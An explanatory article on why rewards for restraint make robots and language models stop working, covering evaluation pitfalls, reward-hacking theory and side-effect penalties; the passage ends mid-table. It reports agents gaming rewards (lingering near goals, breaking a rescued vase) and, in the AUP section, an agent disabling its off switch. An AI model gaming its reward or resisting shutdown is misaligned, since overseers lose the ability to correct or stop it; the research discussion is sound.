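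A loose definition of success can be as misleading as the training score. Li and colleagues counted their DoubleBee robot as having reached its goal only if it was within 25 centimetres horizontally and 15 centimetres vertically, nearly upright, and no longer rotating fast. When they rescored the same recordings by horizontal distance alone, the success rate rose by a factor of up to 6.3. In many of the added successes, the robot had fallen over or was still rotating. Measuring height alone would also have misled them, because the robot's base rises when it leans or lifts one wheel. They therefore required the body to be within 25 degrees of upright in their tests on the real robot.

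The length of the test also matters. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, with limits of 200, 500 or 10,000 steps per episode. The car loses a point at every step, so a car that never gets up the hill loses only 200 points under the shortest limit. The shorter limits made average performance look better and hid much of the variation between runs.

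The engineer should also measure distance and simplicity in the same long episodes, to catch any walker that starts walking and then stops, as some of Gillen and Byl's walkers may have done.

### Step 3: Show every seed

An average over seeds may not describe any of the trained robots, as when averages combined Gillen and Byl's walkers that walked with those that only stood. Patterson and colleagues found the same problem when they trained 1,000 agents on the car task with DQN, a common training method. The average return was about −425, but the most common score was about −450, and a smaller group of agents scored about −250.

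A *confidence interval*, the usual error bar around an average, does not reveal such a split. Suppose that 70 out of 100 walkers score 3,300 points, while the other 30 stand still and score 1,000. The average is 2,610, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2,400 to 2,800. No walker scores near that range, and training more walkers would only narrow it. Patterson and colleagues also describe the *tolerance interval*, which estimates the range that contains a chosen share of the runs, such as 90 per cent. Here it would stretch from 1,000 to 3,300, however many walkers the engineer trained. Plotting a dot for each run is simpler and shows the two groups.

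Another popular statistic, the *interquartile mean*, discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If 5 of 20 walkers stand still, it discards all 5. Patterson and colleagues consider it most useful for averaging over many tasks of very different difficulty. They warn that it can hide real failures on a single task. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and discarding those runs would have made the method look safer than it was.

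The number of seeds needed depends on what the engineer wants to know. *CRAX* (2026) measured how quickly confidence intervals shrink as seeds are added, for eight training methods on a set of simulated tasks. On most tasks, seeds beyond the fifth added little precision. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results, while the next 17 did not.

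Detecting an occasional collapse takes more seeds than estimating a typical return. If each run collapses with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs show no collapse is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

Gillen and Byl's walkers trained with the lower estimate had a 30 per cent collapse rate. At that rate, the chance of seeing no collapse is 34 per cent with three seeds, 17 per cent with five and 3 per cent with ten. Rarer failures are easier to miss. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5 per cent of DQN runs failed badly, so ten runs had a 60 per cent chance of including no failures. They needed about 20 runs to show the variation properly and 30 to estimate the average accurately. If all ten runs succeed, the collapse rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

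Small groups of seeds can also make identical methods look different. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten half-cheetah runs that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test ($p = 0.0016$). An engineer comparing five runs with a simplicity term against five without one could mistake such a difference for an effect of the term.

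Training runs with different seeds can score alike even if they all fail. Ten motionless walkers, for example, would all score about 1,000 points. *LoComposition* (2026) reports narrower confidence intervals at higher energy weights for a four-legged robot and suggests that training had become more consistent. This interpretation is plausible because the robot still learned to walk at every weight tested, but the narrower intervals alone could not have established it.

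The engineer should therefore define collapse before training, for instance as covering less than one metre in an episode, and report how many runs collapsed. Even if the engineer keeps only the best run, they should report how many runs they chose it from.

### Step 4: Compare simplicity at equal progress

Li and colleagues compared energy use only at an equal number of steps climbed, so that a robot would not look efficient because it did less. Comparing energy this way can change which controller looks best. One controller learned to vary the propellers' thrust continuously, while two others switched between low and high thrust whenever they detected a step. The table shows their results on steps 6 centimetres high.

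| Thrust control | Episodes with at least one step climbed | Average power | Energy when exactly one step was climbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 39.8% | 286 W | 658 J |
| Switching, lower setting | 28.8% | 264 W | 707 J |
| Switching, higher setting | 25.6% | 321 W | 794 J |

The continuous controller uses less energy for the same climb than the switching controller with the lower setting, and it also climbs more often, although the switching controller looks the most efficient when judged by average power.

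But comparing only successful climbs leaves out the energy used in failed attempts. The real robot used the most energy, 1,788 joules, in a run where it jammed against a step, compared with an average of 823 for completed climbs. An engineer can include the failures by dividing the energy used in all attempts by the number of successes. If a failed attempt used as much energy as a one-step climb, DoubleBee would need about 1,400 joules per success with no energy penalty, 1,650 at a weight of 4 and 4,300 at a weight of 8. On this assumption, the penalty increased the energy needed per success even though it reduced the energy used in each successful climb. Li and colleagues do not give the average energy of failed attempts, so the true figures could be quite different.

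Successful climbs may also be the ones on easier terrain. Li and colleagues tested their controllers on matching sets of terrains and goals, so a stricter comparison could use only the episodes that both controllers completed.

Many studies of legged robots report the *cost of transport*, which Liang and colleagues define as the energy used per distance travelled. This corrects for how far the robot went but not for how hard the ground was. In *LoComposition*, raising the energy weight lowered the cost of transport but also made the robot less likely to spend energy on crossing difficult terrain. A robot that stops at the first large obstacle can have a low cost of transport because it walked only on the easy part of the course. The engineer should compare robots over the same stretch of ground and report how many crossed it.

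If a slow walker has a lower mesh dimension than a fast one, the difference may come from its speed rather than from the simplicity term. Comparing the complexity of walkers at matched speeds, or plotting mesh dimension against speed for every seed, would help to separate the two effects.

### Step 5: Check what counts as a failure in robustness tests

Gillen and Byl tested whether simpler motion made their simulated figures more robust. They added noise to the actions or the observations, or pushed the figure. In the push test, the figure had a one in five chance at each step of being pushed with fixed strength in a random direction. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in failure, first for policies trained without mesh dimension and then for those trained on return divided by the lower mesh dimension.

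| Figure | Noise in actions: without / with | Noise in observations: without / with | Pushes: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.03 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.10 |
| Walker | 0.28 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.00 |

Failures became rarer in eight of the nine tests, and the pushed walkers stopped failing altogether. But Gillen and Byl define failure as an episode ending early, which a walker can avoid by standing still. They do not say whether these failure rates include the three of ten walkers that stood still.

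Suppose that they do, and that the three standing walkers never fell. The other seven would have failed in about 4 per cent of episodes with noisy actions, 14 per cent with noisy observations and none with pushes. Most of the improvement under noisy actions and pushes would remain, but about half of the improvement under noisy observations would disappear. Standing still could explain the whole improvement under pushes only if the three standing walkers had previously accounted for every fall, which would mean they fell in two thirds of their episodes. This is therefore reasonable evidence that the walking gaits became sturdier, though their lower returns suggest they were also slower, which may have helped.

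The half-cheetah's rates are harder to interpret. According to Farama Foundation, its episodes never end early, even in the older version that Gillen and Byl used. Its failure rate should therefore have been zero by their stated definition. They must have used another criterion for this figure or changed the simulator, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

We also cannot tell from the failure rates which simulated figure is sturdiest, because the disturbances differed. For each test, Gillen and Byl searched for a disturbance that made the policies trained without mesh dimension fail about 20 per cent of the time. The noise in the walker's actions was three times as strong as the noise in the hopper's.

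A better metric for the walker would be the share of disturbed episodes in which it covers a set distance without falling. A walker that stands still scores zero, so the metric passes the test in step 1. Reporting the fall rate and the distance separately for each seed would also show which walkers avoided falling by standing still.

### Partial collapse

A robot can keep moving and still fail at its task. A walker that moves at 0.3 metres per second for a full episode covers only 2.4 metres but earns about 1,300 points, which is enough to pass a threshold set just above the 1,000 points for standing.

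The simulated dog that crawled when it should have run is a similar case. Peri and colleagues could tell that its return was low because they had trained other dogs with smaller penalties. Without such a comparison, the engineer needs to measure speed and watch recordings. Logging which body parts touch the ground would also distinguish crawling from running.

A robot trained with a minimum speed may settle at that minimum, as the walking humanoid of Bohez and colleagues nearly settled at its minimum reward. It would pass a test with the same threshold, but the pass wouldn't show how close its speed is to the limit. A plot of its speed over time would show the values bunched there. Testing it on slightly rougher ground or with a heavier load would show whether it can still reach the minimum speed in harder conditions.

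*Lingering* is harder to notice because it can produce a high return. Without the remaining-time bonus that Li and colleagues added, reaching the goal would give DoubleBee 1,000 points, while making no progress gives about 9 points per step. With more than 111 steps (about 2.2 seconds) left, the robot would earn more by waiting near the goal until time ran out than by finishing at once. It would earn even more by waiting and then entering the goal at the last moment, which would count as a success.

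The bonus adds 9 points for each step remaining, so a robot that arrives at step 150 of 600 receives $1{,}000 + 9 \times 450 = 5{,}050$ points. If it waits nearby and arrives at the very end, it receives 4,050 points for waiting and 1,000 for the goal, which is the same total. Training slightly discounts later rewards, so arriving early should be worth more.

The balance depends on the figure of 9, which Li and colleagues call an approximate offset. A robot that earned 10 points per step near the goal would gain 450 points by waiting there from step 150. Li and colleagues also penalised stalling near the goal. An engineer can detect stalling in a test by recording how long the robot takes to finish and how much of that time it spends near the goal.

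A robot that stops near an obstacle may be stuck. After some failed climbs, the real DoubleBee stayed leaning against the step with its wheels slipping and did not back away to try again. Recording power as well as position helps detect this, because a stuck robot may keep drawing a lot of power without moving.

### Practitioners' reports of robots that barely move

Developers of legged robots commonly penalise standing still, even when they already reward movement. osrbot's *Design Notes*, which document a robot trained to adjust a rhythmic reference gait, list a penalty weight of 4.6 for standing still when commanded to move and 2.8 for moving backwards. The list does not show how often the robot stood still without the penalty.

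A robot may barely move even when the reward is not the problem. In the forum post *Custom Quadruped Policy Works in IsaacLab but Fails in IsaacSim*, a developer describes a spider-like robot that walked well in the simulator used for training but only wiggled slightly in another. The developer had already compared simulation step lengths and motor settings and tried scaling the actions differently. An engineer whose robot barely moves should first run the same saved policy in the original training simulator. If the robot walks there, the cause is probably a mismatch between the two systems, and changing the penalty weight is unlikely to fix it.

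## Why objectives that reward restraint fail to reward success

Among controllers that already do their task, simpler behaviour often goes with better performance, because clumsy controllers waste effort. But the simplest possible controllers do nothing. Engineers form their view of simplicity mostly from the working controllers they keep, while training also searches through the ones that fail.

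### How the correlation reverses

The table gives invented figures for five walkers over an eight-second episode.

| Walker | Effort | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 3 | 16 |
| Wobbling walk | 5 | 15 |
| Thrashing run | 6 | 11 |
| Shuffle | 1 | 1 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |

Training on low effort alone would produce the walker that stands still. Across all five walkers, the correlation between effort and distance is +0.78, so those that use less effort tend to travel less far. An engineer who had seen only the three that travel could reasonably expect a reward for low effort to produce good walking, because the correlation among them is −0.87 and those that use less effort tend to go farther.

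The sign of the correlation depends on which failures the engineer counts. Adding five walkers that thrash on the floor, each with an effort of 6 and no distance, would make the correlation slightly negative again. Training would still produce a walker that stands still, because it minimises effort regardless of how much the average failure uses.

Adding distance to the objective only partly helps. If the score is distance minus twice the effort, the five walkers score 10, 5, −1, −1 and 0. The steady walk is now the best policy, and by the threshold formula it beats standing still until the weight on effort exceeds about 5.3. But the thrashing run scores less than standing still, so if training hasn't found a better policy than thrashing, it may make the walker stop, as probably happened with the Minitaur.

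### What theory predicts about proxy objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study objectives that leave out things people value. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but limited resources keep them from all being high at once. A robot maximises an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

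Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the total value falls below any given level. Roughly, states of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

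An objective that rewards only simplicity nearly fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with progress as the omitted attribute. However, they assume that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. This is no longer true once a walker is standing still, because walking backwards also takes effort. Progress therefore falls only to zero, and a motionless walker in a simulator loses only the value of the task. Most objectives for robots also include the task return, so collapse comes from a badly chosen weight or poor training, which the theorems do not cover. The theorems fit better when the reward omits part of what makes a gait good. For example, the robot trained by Peri and colleagues saved torque by dragging two of its legs.

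Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

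*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that, on any set of policies where action probabilities can vary freely by small amounts, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often the policy visits it, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

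The theorem applies to an effort penalty, which also adds up over states and actions, though the proof covers only systems with finitely many states. Subtracting $\lambda C$ from the return changes the objective's direction unless effort and return rank policies identically, so the penalised objective is hackable at almost any positive weight. The theorem therefore cannot be used to distinguish a harmless weight from one that stops the robot. It does not cover mesh dimension, which is a property of a whole trajectory rather than a sum over steps.

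Skalse and colleagues also show that the conflict remains even among nearly optimal policies. But some of this conflict is deliberate when an engineer wants simple motion. A proxy that scores a slightly slower walk higher if it takes half the effort is hackable with respect to distance, but the engineer may want that walk. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to bad behaviour.

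Finite lists of policies are different. On the three working walkers in the table, low effort gives the same ranking as distance, so it is unhackable there. Adding the motionless walker makes it hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that finite lists allow proxies that are unhackable without copying the true ranking, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it or rate the two equally.

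One practical conclusion that Skalse and colleagues draw is to limit which policies training can choose, as a floor on return does.

Rewarding a means to a task can also keep an agent from finishing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a goal worth $M$ points. The proxy reward adds $M/20$ for each step in the intermediate state. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a long time. If each round trip takes 100 steps, going for the goal earns an average of $M/100$ per step, so staying in the intermediate state earns five times as much. A walker's survival bonus works similarly, since staying upright is a means to walking.

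### Penalties on side effects

AI safety researchers have tried to stop agents from causing damage that the task reward does not account for, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. A *side-effect penalty* reduces the agent's reward when it changes the world, so the designer does not have to list every kind of damage. The do-nothing policy for this penalty is to leave the world unchanged.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward for auxiliary goal $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward is

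$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

The penalty measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve later. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 4, 6 and 10 points after doing nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent cannot get it out, leaves them worth 4, 3 and 5. The total change is 8 points out of 20, so the penalty is $(8/20)\lambda = 0.4\lambda$. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

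Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In most of them, the agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. The agent can then collect no more auxiliary reward, so every $Q_i$ drops to zero and the fraction in the formula equals 1. The net reward for reaching the goal is therefore $1-\lambda$, which is 0.33 points at the default weight of $\lambda = 0.67$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes. At very low weights, the agent pushed the crate into the corner.

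In one of the worlds, a switch turns the agent off after two steps unless the agent disables it first, and the designers want the agent to accept being turned off. The version of AUP that compares only one step ahead disabled the switch at every weight up to 1, because a single step of inaction still left the agent on. Above 1 it left the switch alone, but at those weights it would not have finished its task in the other worlds. A version that simulated several steps ahead accounted for delayed effects and got the best outcome in all five worlds at a weight of 0.67, so it did not need a weight above 1.

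Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise the loss of options more directly. Let $\operatorname{reach}(x,y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1. Their penalty is

$$d(s,s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(\operatorname{reach}(s',y)-\operatorname{reach}(s,y),\,0\bigr),$$

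where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The designer subtracts $\lambda d$ from the reward.

In a world of 100 states, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, but it has to move a box on the way. The careful route pushes the box to one side and makes 5 states unreachable, while the careless route pushes it into a corner and makes 40 unreachable. If the objective penalises each change once, by the weight times the fraction of states made unreachable, a weight of 100 leaves 45 points for the careful route and 10 for the careless one. At a weight of 1,000, the careful route earns nothing, and above that the agent scores higher by staying where it is. If reachability measures only whether the agent can reach a state, however slowly, actions that it can undo carry no penalty, and it can move about freely at any weight.

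Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result for each type of penalty. With suitable baselines, relative reachability did nearly as well as possible in all three of their main worlds. But they chose each weight using a hidden score that included the side effects. A designer who could compute that score in practice could put it in the reward instead of using it to tune a penalty, so the results show that a good weight exists but give little help in finding one.

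The choice of baseline determines whether doing nothing gets the best score. In one simulated environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty grows when the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. Comparing instead with what would have happened had the agent done nothing throughout removes this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward, then put the vase back to break, as the vase would have done without the agent. A *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, avoids both problems and guarantees that inaction has a penalty of zero.

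*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells, which do not affect its reward. The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

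| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | Similar | About 75% |

AUP did not always reduce reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that its penalty may have guided the agent's learning as well as restraining its behaviour.

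On the easier building task, they then tested weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At the default of 0.1, AUP earned 98 per cent of PPO's return with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at 1 and 5 the agent "stops moving entirely". A tenfold increase from the default was therefore enough to stop the agent from moving.

A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, failed in another way. Where new cells kept appearing by themselves, agents trained with this penalty usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. They did not learn to stand still, because standing still could not keep the environment in its starting state.

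In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that in some environments no penalty weight $\lambda$ gives an agent that is both safe and useful. In a chaotic environment, an ordinary movement can change the future almost as much as a harmful act. Suppose that each ordinary step changes the world by 5 units, a harmful step changes it by 6, and a task worth 10 points takes 20 steps. The agent will do the task only if $\lambda$ is below 0.1. At that weight, replacing an ordinary step with a harmful one adds less than 0.1 points to the penalty, so the agent will accept the harm for almost any shortcut. Lindner and colleagues add that better forecasting makes this worse, because an agent that can predict every consequence will predict a large impact from everything it does. They conclude that the penalty has to distinguish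 harmful changes from neutral ones, which requires some information about what people value.

*Low impact agency* (2023) proposes starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes the task. The paper acknowledges that designers may be wrong about which weights are safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Wherever inaction is harmless, an agent can satisfy this limit without ever finishing a task, just as it can with an energy cap.

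### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* describes living things as acting to keep their long-run surprise low. Surprise means $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that an internal model assigns to an observation $o$. One objection is that an animal could avoid nearly all surprise by sitting in a dark room. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that because dark rooms have limited appeal, perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise.

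Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* restates the reply by distinguishing the entropy of the states an animal visits, which a dark room does minimise, from the average surprise of those states under a model that evolution and experience have given the animal.

Suppose an animal's model gives total darkness a probability of 1 per cent and divides the other 99 per cent equally among four ordinary views. As long as the model does not change, sitting in a dark room produces $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of surprise at every moment, even though nothing in the room changes, compared with about 2 bits for moving among the four views.

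The reply answers the objection by including the animal's needs in its model as expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes these expectations as prior preferences and notes that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the dark. The preferences therefore serve the same purpose as a robot's task reward. Whether an agent that minimises surprise leaves the room depends on the expectations in its model. If the model learns only from recent experience, an agent that stays in the dark long enough comes to expect darkness, and the original objection applies again.

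Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with a model of this kind. It starts each episode afresh and learns from the states that the agent has visited so far. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ is the model fitted to the earlier states. The agent also receives $\theta$ as an input, so it can learn to shape its own later expectations.

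Tetris shows why this need not lead to inactivity. Blocks keep falling, and they pile up unless the player clears rows. If a square near the top has been empty in 90 per cent of states so far, leaving it empty earns $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.1$ and filling it earns $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. If the agent does nothing, blocks soon fill the upper squares and it earns the lower reward. Berseth and colleagues' agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward from the game, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing.

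Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and another kept its balance on a pedestal while random forces and thrown objects hit it. Berseth and colleagues call these environments *unstable*, meaning that disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. They acknowledge that a surprise-minimising agent may find a trivial solution in a static environment.

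Even in an unstable environment, an agent trained to minimise surprise may not learn to reach a low-surprise state. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed every episode. It did not learn to reach the room by minimising surprise alone. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to accept more surprise early on in return for much less later.

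Berseth and colleagues measure an environment's instability by comparing the entropy under a surprise-minimising agent and under a novelty-seeking agent with the entropy under an agent that acts at random, then adding the two differences. Lower scores mean more instability. Tetris scores $-11.9 + 1.5 = -10.4$, because random play is already about as disorderly as novelty-seeking, and reducing the disorder takes skill. The Atari game Berzerk scores $-2.9 + 17.2 = 14.3$, and they expected their surprise-minimising method to do badly on games like it.

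The measure compares the agent with random actions, so it does not show whether a motionless agent would do well. In the game Gravitar, the surprise-minimising agent's entropy was 26.5 lower than that of random play, but it could have achieved this either by skill or by keeping still. Scoring a do-nothing policy too would help to distinguish these explanations.

Adding the surprise term to a task reward helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk faster and with fewer falls. It helped more when Berseth and colleagues first gave the model eight recordings of walking. This resembles the reply to the dark-room objection, since the model then assigns high probability to walking from the start. But the task reward was also present, so the experiment does not show that the recordings alone would have kept the humanoid moving.

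*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) found that neither minimising nor maximising entropy produces intelligent behaviour in every environment. The paper's agent switches between the two, depending on which gives it more control over the entropy around it.

### A quiet state that is cheap to reach and to keep

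An agent trained for restraint collapses only if some quiet state is cheap to reach and cheap to keep. Let a working policy earn $w$ points per step on the full training objective, including the task reward. Suppose that a quiet state earns $q$ points per step, takes $K$ points to reach and a further $k$ points per step to maintain. Over $T$ steps, going quiet scores higher when

$$T\,(q-k-w) > K .$$

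If $q=1$, $w=0.8$, $K=50$ and $k=0$, going quiet is better in any episode longer than 250 steps. If staying quiet loses 0.3 points per step, going quiet is never better.

| Case | Quiet state | Cost to reach | Cost to keep | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker with a survival bonus | Standing | Low | Low | Sometimes stood still |
| AUP with a high weight | Leaving the world alone | None | None | Did not finish or did not move |
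| Tetris | A low pile of blocks | Low | Constant skilled play | Played well |
| Humanoid on a pedestal | Balancing | Low | Constant correction | Balanced actively |
| Maze with enemies | The safe room | High | Low | Got there only with an exploration bonus |

Collapse requires a quiet state that is easy to maintain, but such a state is not enough to cause it. A half-cheetah can stand still as easily as a walker, but without a survival bonus its $q$ is too low for collapse.

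Making the quiet state harder to keep does not always help a policy learn the task. Pushing a walker at random during training forces it to correct its balance, but it can do that while staying in place. The disturbance has to be one that the policy can counter only by doing the task. Berseth and colleagues put a humanoid on a small platform that carried it backwards at 1 metre per second, so it had to move forward to stay on. With surprise minimisation alone it learned to jump forward, but it needed an added reward for novelty to develop a better walking gait.

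### When doing nothing is the right default

Inactivity has counted as failure so far, but it may be the better outcome where an action can do lasting harm. In their grid worlds, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli gave 1 point for finishing the task and subtracted 2 for a side effect. Finishing without the side effect therefore scores 1, doing nothing scores 0 and finishing with the side effect scores −1. If the agent cannot tell in advance whether an attempt will cause the side effect, it should act only when the probability of causing it is below one half. In the world with the off switch, the best available outcome is for the agent to let itself be turned off with its task unfinished.

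An engineer can weigh collapse in the same way. Suppose that each finished task earns 1 point and each side effect loses 2. Without a penalty in training, 100 agents all finish and 10 of them cause a side effect, for a total of $100-20=80$ points. With a penalty, 30 agents stop and 70 finish safely, for a total of 70, so the penalty is not worth using. If each side effect lost 20 points instead, the totals would be −100 without the penalty and 70 with it, and the penalty would be worth using despite the 30 unfinished tasks.

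Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a stronger version of this conclusion. They consider a robot that might destroy any amount of something its objective omits for a tiny gain in something the objective includes. The only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch the robot off at once, which also guarantees no gain. They call this result "unsatisfying" and get a better one by making two assumptions. The robot gives up omitted things only when that helps its objective, and a person regularly updates the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. The person can then guarantee steady improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates.

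Designers can also usually see and correct inaction. If an agent stands still, they can lower the weight and try again, but they cannot repair every kind of damage that a more active agent might cause. This is the best reason to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent performs the task when testing on real equipment or near people. It matters little in a simulator, where a fall does no damage and a motionless walker only uses up computing time.

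Doing nothing is not always safe, however. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if the agent stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an unsafe default also distorts the penalty. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline is always a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. They suggest a default such as following the road, though they find it hard to define one that suits every task. A legged robot on a staircase has the same problem, because cutting power to its motors could make it fall on someone. Its safe default would be to hold its pose or sit down, and an engineer may have to train that behaviour too.

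## Length penalties in language-model training

When developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems, they often penalise output length. The penalty can cause a collapse similar to a robot's, in which the model stops reasoning and gives short answers that are often wrong. However, unlike a robot that has to walk but stays still, a model that gives short answers can still succeed at its task.

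### How the training works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *reasoning model* writes out its working before its final answer. The model corresponds to a robot's policy, each token to an action, and the whole response to an episode.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model of that name, describes the usual reward for problems with known answers, which is 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a popular training method, the computer samples several responses to the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

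$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)} .$$

Training then makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

This reward is the same whether a correct answer takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Kimi's responses grew much longer during training, which improved its results but made it slower and more expensive to run. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a model for the sum of 1 and 1, and it wrote more than a page, with digressions on apples, set theory and Roman numerals. After they trained it with a length penalty, it answered in a few lines.

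### Accuracy at different weights and limits

Arora and Zanette penalise only right answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer of $\ell$ tokens earns

$$1-\lambda f(\ell), \qquad f(\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell-m)/s}},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's right answers to the same problem. The function $f$ stays between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 for an answer of average length.

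They trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for 100 rounds at each of five length-penalty weights. The table gives accuracy and average length on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH-500) and a mathematics competition (AIME 2024).

| $\lambda$ | GSM8K: accuracy / tokens | MATH-500: accuracy / tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% / 1,626 | 93.3% / 4,044 | 55.7% / 13,173 |
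| 0 | 93.6% / 1,346 | 92.7% / 3,340 | 53.7% / 11,725 |
| 0.05 | 92.7% / 943 | 92.3% / 3,259 | 56.0% / 10,768 |
| 0.1 | 91.7% / 813 | 92.1% / 2,824 | 51.3% / 10,893 |
| 0.2 | 88.9% / 249 | 88.3% / 1,978 | 53.3% / 9,209 |
| 0.4 | 82.3% / 106 | 83.3% / 1,719 | 51.3% / 9,832 |

On MATH-500, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 cut length by 15 per cent and accuracy by less than a point. Raising it to 0.4 cut length by another 39 per cent and accuracy by almost 9 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so its accuracy figures are too noisy to show a trend.

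Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under their reward is as accurate as the best policy without a penalty. The proof assumes that the model can learn to answer every problem correctly every time. They suggest that a penalty weight of 0.4 lowered accuracy because responses shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a token limit instead of a weighted length penalty. A response longer than 4,000 tokens earned nothing, and a correct answer within the limit earned the full point. They also changed the training method, and then trained the model further on problems it usually solved, with a limit of 2,000 tokens.

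| Model | MATH: accuracy / tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, original | 93.6% / 3,999 | 55.4% / 13,241 |
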